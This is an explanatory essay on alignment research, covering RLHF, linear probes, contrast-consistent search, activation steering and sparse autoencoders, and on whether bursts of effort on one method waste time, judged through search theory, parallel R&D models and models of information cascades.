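# Did bursts of effort on new alignment methods waste research time or search the options efficiently?

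## Method booms in alignment research and the dispute over them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The field is young, and its researchers don't agree on which methods will work on future systems. Several times since 2017, many of them have taken up the same new method at about the same time, and some of those methods later fell short of expectations. The best documented case is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a language model's internal activity. Many researchers took it up in 2024, and by March 2025 one of the leading teams was cutting back its work on it. Researchers disagree about whether bursts like this waste scarce research time or are a quick way to find out what works.

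### The methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model on people's choices between its outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a second network, the reward model, to those choices. It gives the two clips scores a and b, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), so a clip that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. A standard learning algorithm then trained the agent to collect high scores. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach the simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022),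 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, after first training it to imitate answers people had written. Labellers preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

The other methods concern a language model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. Researchers can read and overwrite all of these numbers but don't know what most of them mean.

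A linear probe is the simplest tool for testing whether a network's internal activity contains a particular kind of information. A researcher collects labelled examples, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless, and records the network's activity on each one. The researcher then fits a classifier that multiplies each recorded number by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure a network without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured, which shows where in the network usable information about the answer builds up. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are "a really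 simple, really boring technique" that works. In the dispute over method booms, probes matter mainly as a baseline, an existing method that takes little compute and that a new method ought to beat.

Probes usually need labels, and for some questions nobody has reliable ones. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding, without labels, what a model treats as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to assign each version a probability of being true, p and q. Training minimizes the sum of a consistency term, (p − (1 − q))², which is zero when p and q sum to one, and a confidence term, the square of the smaller probability. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that hedges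 with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25. Accuracy averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for taking the models' own answers (after correcting for a bias toward one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The gain over the models' own answers was modest, but Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a way to learn what a model knows even when its output is false.

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activity at one layer for each, and subtracted the second from the first. They multiplied this difference, the steering vector, by a chosen strength and added it back in while the model processed new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration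 of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, bring up weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without steering. The method needs as few as two prompts and no training. Later versions average the difference over many positive and negative examples, which makes the vector more robust, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026).

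Probes and steering both require the researcher to pick a concept first. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the more ambitious aim of listing the concepts a model uses without naming any in advance. Reading these concepts from single neurons, the individual positions in a layer's list of numbers, is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

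The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours stored in two dimensions, at 120-degree angles to each other. If one colour is active at strength 1, measuring along the other two directions gives −0.5 each, and a network can remove that interference with a function that sets negative numbers to zero. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and nothing remains. So overlapping works only when few concepts are active at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in a tiny network with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 90%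 of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it was "very unclear" how far this would generalise to real networks.

An SAE is a small network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of items from a learned dictionary, much larger than the number of neurons, with only a few items active at once. Each item is a direction, and the hope is that each stands for one concept. In the notation of Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises

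L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

where z is the original activity, ẑ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and h is the list of strengths at which the dictionary items are active. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty: the sum of the strengths, times a constant α that the researcher chooses.

A made-up example shows what the penalty does. A layer has two neurons, with activations 3 and 4 on some input, and the dictionary has three items: the first neuron alone (1, 0), the second alone (0, 1), and a diagonal (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reproduce (3, 4) exactly by using the first two items at strengths 3 and 4, or by using the diagonal at strength 5. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the diagonal. If the diagonal tracks something a person can name, the two activations become readable. With α at 2,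 the best solution is the diagonal at strength 4, which reconstructs only (2.4, 3.2) but lowers the penalty by 2 while adding a squared error of 1. A stronger penalty therefore gives a sparser but less faithful description, and in a real SAE, where training also has to find the dictionary, no setting of α is obviously correct.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activity and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 items. Many of the items looked interpretable. They also looked for a metric for whether an SAE had worked, but found nothing satisfactory. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against. In much of the later work, researchers could measure whether an SAE was sparse and faithful without knowing whether it was useful.

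### What counts as a boom

A method boom is a period in which a large share of a field's researchers work on one new method. The usual list of these booms starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in June 2017, which was applied to instruction-following language models in March 2022. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) followed in December 2022, activation steering in August 2023, and the first large demonstration of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in October 2023.

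These bursts varied in size, and head counts are scarce even for SAEs. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, summarising a July 2025 interview with Nanda, called SAEs the biggest bet of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. He said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a self-described outsider put the SAE share of the work at 50%. A rough estimate from these figures is a hundred people, though that could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Nanda's team also used 20 petabytes of storage, and about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, on the SAEs for a single family of models, Google's Gemma 2.

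### Costly bandwagon or fast test

Critics see the SAE boom as a bandwagon that drew in researchers who could have been working on neglected problems. They say people joined because others were joining, well before anyone had shown that SAEs beat cheaper tools at a useful task. Daniel Tan, a researcher who later turned against mechanistic interpretability, recalls having "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon" after becoming convinced that such methods would finally explain language models from end to end. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem from December 2024, argues more broadly that most safety researchers work on what is easy and neglect the problems that plausibly must be solved for humanity to survive. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has criticised the investment in mechanistic interpretability on partly similar grounds.

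Defenders of the SAE boom argue that concentrating effort on the method tested it quickly. Had SAEs worked as hoped, they would have made many other interpretability tasks much easier, and it was hard to learn whether they worked without building good ones and trying them. With so many people looking, researchers found serious flaws within about a year and a half; a few isolated researchers might have needed far longer. Partial statements of this view are easier to find than full ones. A participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* holds that some investment in very speculative research can be well worth it even without a clear theory of how it will prove useful, but would still rather see research either prove itself on a task or come with a clear argument for its eventual use. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the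 interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso (posting as agarriga) thinks the backlash has gone too far, but admits to having had no help from SAEs in their own research.

Many researchers hold a mixture of the two views, including those who did most to end the boom. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of the Google DeepMind team, reported that SAEs had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, but they also wrote that the strongest argument for the large investment had been the hope of a transformative tool, and that SAEs still had uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the Google DeepMind team more bluntly admits to "significant tactical errors" and slow progress. It blames these on tracking reconstruction error and sparsity instead of using proxy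 tasks, meaning measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. The team writes that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it learned little about whether SAEs could make any piece of a model's activity readable, and that it learned far more from work on proxy tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, also argues for grounding research in such tasks. Both sides can cite these accounts, because the boom did produce an answer but its participants think they could have had it sooner.

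The technical question is also unresolved. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

Part of the dispute is about how many people should have worked on a method. Critics tend to question whether it was worth so many people, while defenders argue that it was worth trying. Someone can think both that testing SAEs was an excellent idea and that the hundredth person to join added very little.

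### When effort counts as wasted

Effort on a method was wasted if another use of the same people and computing power had a higher expected value, given the evidence at the time. Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a new method has a 10% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worth nothing, while more work on an established method is certain to be worth 8 units. The new method has an expected value of 10, so it is the better choice, even though it will fail nine times in ten. Calling it a mistake because it failed would be outcome bias, as would praising a reckless choice because it happened to succeed.

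Applying this standard takes estimates of four quantities, beginning with the information gained. In the same example, if a test could reveal in advance whether the new method works, the field would get 100 units in one case out of ten and use the established method, worth 8, in the other nine. That averages 17.2 units, against 10 for choosing the new method without testing it. The information is therefore worth 7.2 units, before subtracting the resources the test uses. The test would be worth running even though it would usually come back negative. Its value comes entirely from better decisions afterwards, so a result that changes nobody's plans is worth nothing by this measure, even if it produces many papers.

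Research takes both person-years, where a person-year is one researcher working full time for a year, and calendar time. Calendar time matters because a later answer can improve fewer decisions, and it matters more to people who expect very capable AI soon. Google DeepMind's team gives this as a reason for preferring work that yields benefits within two to five years.

A failed method can also leave behind software, datasets, findings, and people who have learned to do research. These count in a boom's favour only to the extent that the boom produced more of them than the alternative would have.

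The last quantity, the work that the boom displaced, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what people would have done otherwise. When a researcher drops another alignment project to work on SAEs, the field loses whatever that project would have yielded. Someone who would not otherwise have worked on alignment adds effort, and takes up little of the field's resources beyond mentoring and funding. Both kinds of people probably joined. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is too popular relative to other alignment research, and attributes this to its romance, its good tutorials and the small amount of computing power a beginner needs. Some of the people it attracted that way might otherwise have gone into a more neglected part of alignment, while others might never have entered the field.

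## When a single planner should concentrate effort on one method

Search theory is the study of how to choose among uncertain options when learning about each one takes time or resources. The simplest way to apply it to alignment research is to imagine one planner who assigns every researcher in the field and cares only about the field's total results. No such planner exists, but the planner's choices are a useful standard. If even a well-informed planner would have put much of the field on one method, researchers' crowding onto it isn't by itself evidence of waste.

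### The bandit problem

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and plays one per round. Each play brings in some money and some information about that machine. This creates an explore-exploit trade-off between trying uncertain options to learn about them and using the option that looks best now. Bergemann and Välimäki's *Bandit Problems* surveys the model's uses in economics, and Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* mentions a researcher dividing time among favourite open problems.

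The value of playing one machine depends on what the gambler might later do with all the others, so the problem seems to become unmanageable as the number of machines grows. In 1979 Gittins showed how to reduce it to calculating one number per machine, the Gittins index, which depends only on that machine's own record and prospects. The gambler plays the machine with the highest index, updates that index after seeing the result, and repeats. Weber explains the index as a fair price, the most a gambler would pay per round to keep playing a machine with the freedom to quit at any time. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the general idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one.

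The freedom to quit makes uncertain options more attractive. In one of Weber's examples, a drug has worked for 2 patients out of 5 and another for 6 out of 13. For a doctor who started with no opinion about either, the estimated success rates are 43% and 47%. But if a success in the next round counts for 90% as much as a success now, the first drug has a slightly higher index, and the next patient should get it. The doctor knows less about the first drug, so it's more likely to be much better than it looks, and if it isn't, the doctor can switch to the other. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, proved for some common cases that when two options have the same expected immediate payoff, the more uncertain one gets a larger bonus for learning. A new alignment method deserves a similar bonus over an established one that looks equally good, though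 the bonus shrinks as results come in.

The model fits research imperfectly. It assumes that the gambler plays one machine per round, so the best plan has to be fully concentrated at any moment. It also assumes that the gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, whereas some researchers can test a new method while everyone else keeps using an old one. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) solves a class of problems in which learning about an option is separate from using it. No index like Gittins's identifies the best plan in those problems, but the best plan still involves staying with an option for long stretches.

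### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) studied a problem closer to research. A planner has several closed boxes, pays a fee for each one it opens, and keeps only the best prize found. The boxes could be rival technologies for the same job, and the fee would be the cost of developing one far enough to see whether it works.

Suppose a method costs c to test and turns out to be worth V with probability p, and otherwise nothing. Suppose also that the planner already has a fallback worth y. The test changes the planner's later decision only if the method succeeds, and the gain is then V − y. So the value of information, the average improvement in later decisions, is p(V − y) before subtracting the test's cost. The test is worth running as long as this is more than c. The reservation value z is the fallback at which the planner would be exactly indifferent:

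c = p(V − z), which gives z = V − c/p

Weitzman proved that the best plan is to test the method with the highest reservation value first, then the next highest, and to stop once the best result so far exceeds the reservation value of every untested method. Scully and Terenin point out that this reservation value is a Gittins index.

In a made-up example, a long shot has a 10% chance of being worth 100 units and takes 4 units to test, while a safe method has a 50% chance of being worth 30 units and takes 2 units to test. The planner should test the long shot first because its reservation value is 100 − 4/0.1 = 60, compared with 30 − 2/0.5 = 26 for the safe method. This is true even though the long shot's expected net payoff is only 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6, compared with 0.5 × 30 − 2 = 13 for the safe method.

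Working through both orders shows why. If the planner starts with the safe method, the long shot is worth testing whatever happens, because even a success worth 30 is below 60. That plan yields 17.5 units on average. If the planner starts with the long shot, there is a one in ten chance that it succeeds and the planner can skip the safe method's test, which saves 2 units. That plan yields 17.7. The order makes little difference here, but testing the long shot at all makes a large one, since the safe method alone yields 13. (Scully and Terenin note that in other cases a short-sighted order can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.)

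In Weitzman's own, more surprising example, a company can develop either of two processes, alpha or omega. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, faster and less variable, and it has a higher expected saving. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega 19.7. The company should still start with omega, because the expected value of doing so is 56.3, compared to 55.9 for starting with alpha.

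A planner can reasonably test a method that will probably fail before one that will probably work. Low odds of success alone were therefore not a reason to avoid working on SAEs early, if success would have been transformative. But this ordering is sensitive to estimates that enthusiasts could easily get wrong. In the made-up example, the long shot should no longer be tested first if the prize is worth less than 66, if the chance of success is below about 5.4%, or if the test costs more than 7.4.

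Under the stopping rule, the planner ignores past effort and considers only how much effort the remaining tests would take and what they might find. The better the existing method, the less reason there is to test alternatives. If the existing method is worth 30, the safe method is no longer worth testing, while the long shot remains worth testing until the existing method's value reaches 60. A planner would therefore want to know how well the existing method performs before assigning many people to an alternative.

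The prospects of most research also become clear gradually, and Weitzman's model doesn't let the planner abandon a test partway. Scully and Terenin describe an extension with several stages of inspection, in which an index still gives the best plan. Suppose the planner has spent 2 of the 4 units on the long shot, and disappointing early results have cut its chance of success to 2.5%. Its reservation value is now 100 − 2/0.025 = 20, below the safe method's 26, so the planner should switch with the test half finished. Being able to stop early makes a long shot more attractive at the start, but only if the planner would actually stop.

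Weitzman's planner also can't use a method without testing it first. In the earlier example of a 10% chance of 100 units against a sure 8, the test was worth only 7.2 because the planner could also adopt the new method untested. If that were impossible, the planner would settle for 8 without the test, so the test would be worth 0.1 × (100 − 8) = 9.2. Doval (2017) showed in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that allowing untested adoption can change both the best order of testing and when to stop.

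The rule also assumes the boxes are independent, which is a bigger problem for alignment. Probes, steering and SAEs all rely to some extent on models representing concepts as directions in their internal activity, so evidence about one is partly evidence about the others. Weitzman thought it plausible that a planner should open a box earlier if its contents are informative about other boxes, but found no simple rule for how much earlier. This is one reason to test SAEs early and seriously.

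### Testing several approaches at once

Weitzman's planner tests one option at a time, which is slow. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) developed a model for the US Air Force of when to run competing projects in parallel. Parallel projects make the most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap relative to the whole programme.

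*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) sets out and extends a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two in parallel, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%, and the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype saves more than it costs, even though the Air Force discards one of the two. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

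Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. Allowing up to three attempts costs $80.4 million and takes 65.7 months. Compared with building two prototypes in parallel, this saves $7.6 million but takes about 15 months longer, so it's the better choice only if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

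The atomic bomb programme had strong reasons to avoid delay. US authorities initially supported five ways of producing the bomb material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and continued four of them into production. According to Scherer, the perceived ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge, one of the favourites in December 1941, proved too difficult at the time, and the authorities cancelled its production plant within a year. A planner who had put everyone on the centrifuge might have lost a lot of time.

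Nelson's argument is mostly against concentrating on one method. It supports testing several methods while it's unclear which is best, or several versions of one method, but it gives no reason for a hundred people to work on the same version. Scherer's calculations show that when each attempt has a low chance of success, spreading the attempts over two periods is substantially more profitable than making them all at once, though a third or fourth period adds little. In a case with a 5% chance per attempt and six periods, the cheapest schedule started with 6 attempts and rose to 17 in the last period. An early success would make the larger later rounds unnecessary. A planner would therefore start with a modest group and expand it while the question stayed open. A boom that grows because nobody has settled the question yet could fit this pattern, but the planner would need to keep checking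 that the method was still worth the next round.

### When more people stop helping

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, agree that "parallelism need not imply waste", but their reasoning also explains when it does. Society benefits mainly from the best result, so a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing beyond confirming it. Teams that pursue similar projects also tend to succeed or fail together. Even people who choose projects independently will sometimes duplicate each other's work. Scherer simulated throwing 100 darts at random at a board of 100 possible discoveries, and around 36 of the throws hit a discovery that an earlier throw had already hit.

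Overlapping work limits how much faster a large group can be. Suppose, for illustration, that each researcher working alone has about a 1% chance per month of finding a result that settles whether a method works. If n researchers did entirely separate work, the group would find an answer n times as fast. If their work overlaps by a fraction r, the group is only as fast as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) separate researchers, the formula statisticians use for the effective number of correlated observations. With an illustrative r of 0.1, ten people are as fast as 5.3 separate researchers and a hundred are as fast as 9.2.

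| Researchers | Effective number | Expected months to an answer | Person-months used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 19 | 190 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 13 | 390 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 1,090 |

Going from one person to ten shortens the wait by 81 months for an extra 90 person-months of work, which is well worth it. Going from ten to a hundred shortens it by only about 8 months for an extra 900 person-months. The wait can't fall below 10 months, however many people work on the method. The best group size depends on how much extra work the planner would accept to get an answer sooner. With these numbers, ten people is about right if each month of delay loses the field 11 person-months of work. A hundred is about right only if each month loses around 1,100 person-months, or more than 90 person-years.

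The conclusion depends a lot on the overlap. With no overlap, a hundred people would need one month and use the same 100 person-months as one person working alone. With r = 0.02, they would need about 3 months and 298 person-months, which looks much more reasonable. So whether the hundredth person's work on SAEs was wasted depends largely on whether they were doing something the other ninety-nine weren't. A planner could reduce overlap by assigning people different layers, tasks or model families. Independent researchers have to divide the work themselves, and may also wait for others to do the experiments, as in the model in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005).

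A small group also does worse than this formula implies when there are increasing returns to scale, meaning that a project becomes more productive as it gets bigger. Dasgupta and Maskin make an exception for this case, in which a planner may want only one project. Some of the work on SAEs plausibly had increasing returns, since training good ones took a lot of computing power and engineering that others could then reuse. But this mainly justifies one large, well-funded effort to build shared tools, not many groups each building their own.

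### What deadlines change

Many alignment researchers expect very capable AI soon. These short timelines have two partly offsetting effects on the case for assigning more people to the most promising method.

They make delay more expensive. Weitzman's full formula includes this: if everything the planner gets after a test keeps only a fraction d of its value, then

z = (dpV − c) / (1 − d(1 − p))

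A test slow enough to reduce later value by a tenth (d = 0.9) cuts the reservation value of the long shot above from 60 to about 26. The drop is so large because the planner has to wait for the answer whether or not it's good, and the fallback loses value in the meantime. The long shot is then about level with the safe method, if the safe method's test is quick. Adding people to get the answer sooner could therefore keep a long shot worth testing first.

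But a deadline also leaves less time to use whatever the field learns. Useful months here are those between the answer and the deadline, calculated from the table's illustrative numbers. With five years left, ten people produce about 42 useful months on average and a hundred produce about 49, so the extra ninety people work about 120 person-months for each useful month they add. With one year left, the averages are 3.1 and 4.7, and each added month takes about 390 person-months. The larger group makes a bigger proportional difference when time is short, but adds fewer useful months in total. Shortening the deadline from five years to one therefore strengthens the case for the extra people only if it makes a useful month more than three times as valuable. That could well be true if the last year before very capable AI matters much more than earlier years, but that claim would need its own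 argument.

A deadline can also change which method to test. If there's time for only one test, the planner in the earlier example should choose the safe method, which has an expected 13 units against the long shot's 6. The long shot was the better first test because the planner could fall back on the safe method if it failed. Weitzman likewise expected a binding time limit to push the best plan toward less risky options. So an argument for long shots that assumes time for several attempts doesn't automatically apply to people with short timelines.

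### When concentration is efficient search

A planner would have reason to test a method early if sober estimates gave it the highest reservation value, with a properly measured baseline as the fallback, and if the result could still change what people did afterwards. A method that will probably fail can meet both conditions. To put a large share of the field on it, the planner would also need enough distinct work for the added people, or a test that only works at large scale, and a month's delay would have to do enough harm to justify adding them. Finally, people would have to move on once the method's reservation value fell below that of the alternatives. A planner could arrange that more easily than a field where people have built careers and tools around the method.

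The quality of the tests may matter more than any of this. Suppose, in the calculation above, that better experiments doubled each researcher's chance of settling the question from 1% to 2% per month. Ten people would then need about 9.5 months and 95 person-months, which is faster than a hundred people running the original experiments and uses less than a tenth of the labour. If proxy tasks were more informative about SAEs, as Google DeepMind's team later said, a planner in 2023 should probably have spent the first few months building them before deciding how many people to add.

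## Why many independent researchers crowd onto one method

Alignment researchers choose their own methods or take up their employer's priorities, usually with some idea of what others are working on. Even with no planner assigning people to methods, separate choices like these can produce a good division of labour, and philosophers of science and economists have built models of when they do.

### Good odds for each person, worse odds for the field

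In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual better odds, so everyone chooses it. If it doesn't work on this molecule, they never find the structure, though a few model-builders might have.

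To compare this with what a planner would do, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the chance that the method delivers an answer when n people work on it. One version is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work. A planner with N people should then put

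n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

of them on the first method, because at that point moving one person either way no longer helps.

A made-up field of 100 people has p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.05, so 14 people are enough to reach half of a method's potential.

| How people choose | On the first method | On the second | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the method with better odds | 100 | 0 | 60% |
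| A planner assigns them | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |

The last row shows Kitcher's more hopeful result, which assumes that scientists care only about winning a prize for the discovery and that everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of getting it. If all 100 people work on the first method, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first person to switch would have a 1.5% chance, even though the other method is worse. People therefore keep switching until nobody can gain by it, and a field of prize-seekers does nearly as well as the planned one.

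Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that science already has such an incentive. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and those who were about to make it get almost none. As Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) explain in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Strevens compares this rule with one that rewards scientists according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. The priority rule draws more people to the project with the best prospects while still leaving some on the others. Strevens thinks this is closer to the best split.

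This correction works only if researchers get the reward for succeeding, and Kitcher assumes that anyone can recognise a right answer. Alignment research rarely has answers as easy to recognise as the molecule's structure. During the SAE boom, a researcher could plausibly earn a publication or a job offer by finding features that looked interpretable, well before anyone knew whether SAEs were useful. Credit for taking part doesn't shrink as the crowd grows, and may increase because more people read and cite the work. Kitcher and Strevens show that self-interest can spread researchers out, but their argument gives little reason to think it did so here.

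The models also assume that everyone knows how many people are on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg tested both assumptions by simulating 500 scientists who choose between two equally valuable projects, the harder of which needs more people. The scientists are scattered over a map, and each sees only the choices of those within a certain distance. When they can see everyone, they divide themselves well between the projects. When they can see up to 12 units, which by area is a bit over a third of their colleagues, most of them choose the easier project, a severe misallocation. Below 7 units, or about an eighth of their colleagues, nobody works on the harder one. Each scientist sees an easy project with few people on it and doesn't realise that hundreds of others see the same thing.

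Disagreement about how hard the projects were had a smaller effect, putting between 1% and 12% of the 500 scientists on the wrong project. With only 50 scientists, the share rose to about 17%, and the harder project got too many people instead of too few. The alignment field is closer to this size, so the simulations don't predict whether too many of its researchers will choose easier or harder projects. Muldoon and Weisberg also accept that people in small, tight-knit fields may know well who is working on what. Alignment researchers in 2024 almost certainly knew that SAEs were popular, so not knowing how many others were working on them probably wasn't the main cause of that boom.

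### When choices stop carrying information

A researcher who sees colleagues taking up a method may reasonably treat this as evidence that the method is good. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can mislead a whole group even if everyone reasons correctly. An information cascade begins when the choices people have observed outweigh their own evidence, so they would make the same choice whatever that evidence was. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herding, also in 1992.

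*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, in which Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn. Suppose they are deciding whether to work on a new method, which is equally likely to be useful or useless. Each privately runs a small test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see each other's earlier choices but not the test results, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

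Ann's test is positive, so she joins. Bob can work out her result from her choice. If his own test is positive he joins too, and if it's negative the two results cancel and he flips a coin. Say he joins. Carol knows that Ann's test was positive and that Bob's probably was, which puts the chance that the method is useful at 75%. If her own test is negative, that chance falls only to 57%, so she joins anyway. Dan, who is next, therefore learns nothing about her test from her choice, and he and everyone after him face the same decision she did.

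When a hundred people have joined, their choices still reflect only Ann's and Bob's evidence, so an outsider should put the chance that the method is useful at 75%. The formulas in the 1992 paper imply that, with tests this accurate, the group settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, only slightly less often than the 30% for a single researcher who ignored everyone else. If all hundred had pooled their test results, they would almost never have been wrong.

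Alignment researchers publish results and argue about them publicly, which makes a pure cascade unlikely. In a version of the model where people can see one another's tests, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually gets the answer right. But this helps only if the published results bear on the question, and the early measures of SAE quality mostly didn't. Failures may also go unpublished. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes how science's preference for positive results keeps contrary evidence from coming out, which creates false impressions. A hundred people who read the same few encouraging papers and rarely hear about disappointing experiments could have much less evidence between them than their number suggests.

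Cascades are also fragile. In the example, one published negative result, no more accurate than the private tests, would lower the 75% to 57%, and the next person whose own test was negative would then stay out. So a boom that collapses soon after a few critical papers may have rested on very little evidence. But researchers who follow the evidence closely would also change course quickly, so the speed of the turn away from SAEs doesn't show whether the boom was a cascade.

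People can have good reasons to join a crowd other than trusting its judgement. The 1992 paper distinguishes cascades from cases where a choice becomes more rewarding as more people make it. Someone who took up SAEs in 2024 could use dictionaries that others had trained, follow good tutorials, and find colleagues who could spot mistakes. These advantages may justify joining, but they make the size of the crowd an even poorer guide to whether the method works.

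### Keeping alternatives alive

Cascades happen when people see too little of each other's evidence. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, found in simulations published in 2007 and 2010 that seeing all of it can also cause problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes these simulations. In the simpler version, researchers choose each round between an established method that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or worse. They use whichever looks better, observe their own results and their neighbours', and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

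If an unlucky run of results convinces everyone that the new method is worse, everyone stops using it and nobody gathers the data that would correct the mistake. This can happen quickly when all researchers share their results with each other. If they instead form a ring, where each hears from only two neighbours, someone is likely to keep using the new method long enough to show that it is better. Rings settled on the better method more often than fully connected groups, but took longer. In his 2010 simulations, Zollman found that strong initial opinions could have the same benefit, since stubborn people keep testing a method that others have given up on. But groups that were both poorly connected and very stubborn often failed to agree.

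*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) uses the history of peptic ulcers as a real-world example of a field settling on one theory too early. In the early twentieth century, scientists debated whether stomach acid or bacteria caused the ulcers. In 1954, Palmer's flawed but influential study convinced the field that bacteria couldn't live in the human stomach, and the acid theory prevailed until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned it in the 1980s. This kind of mistake is as likely at the end of a boom as at the start. If everyone stops working on SAEs after reading the same negative result, nobody may notice that a better version would have worked.

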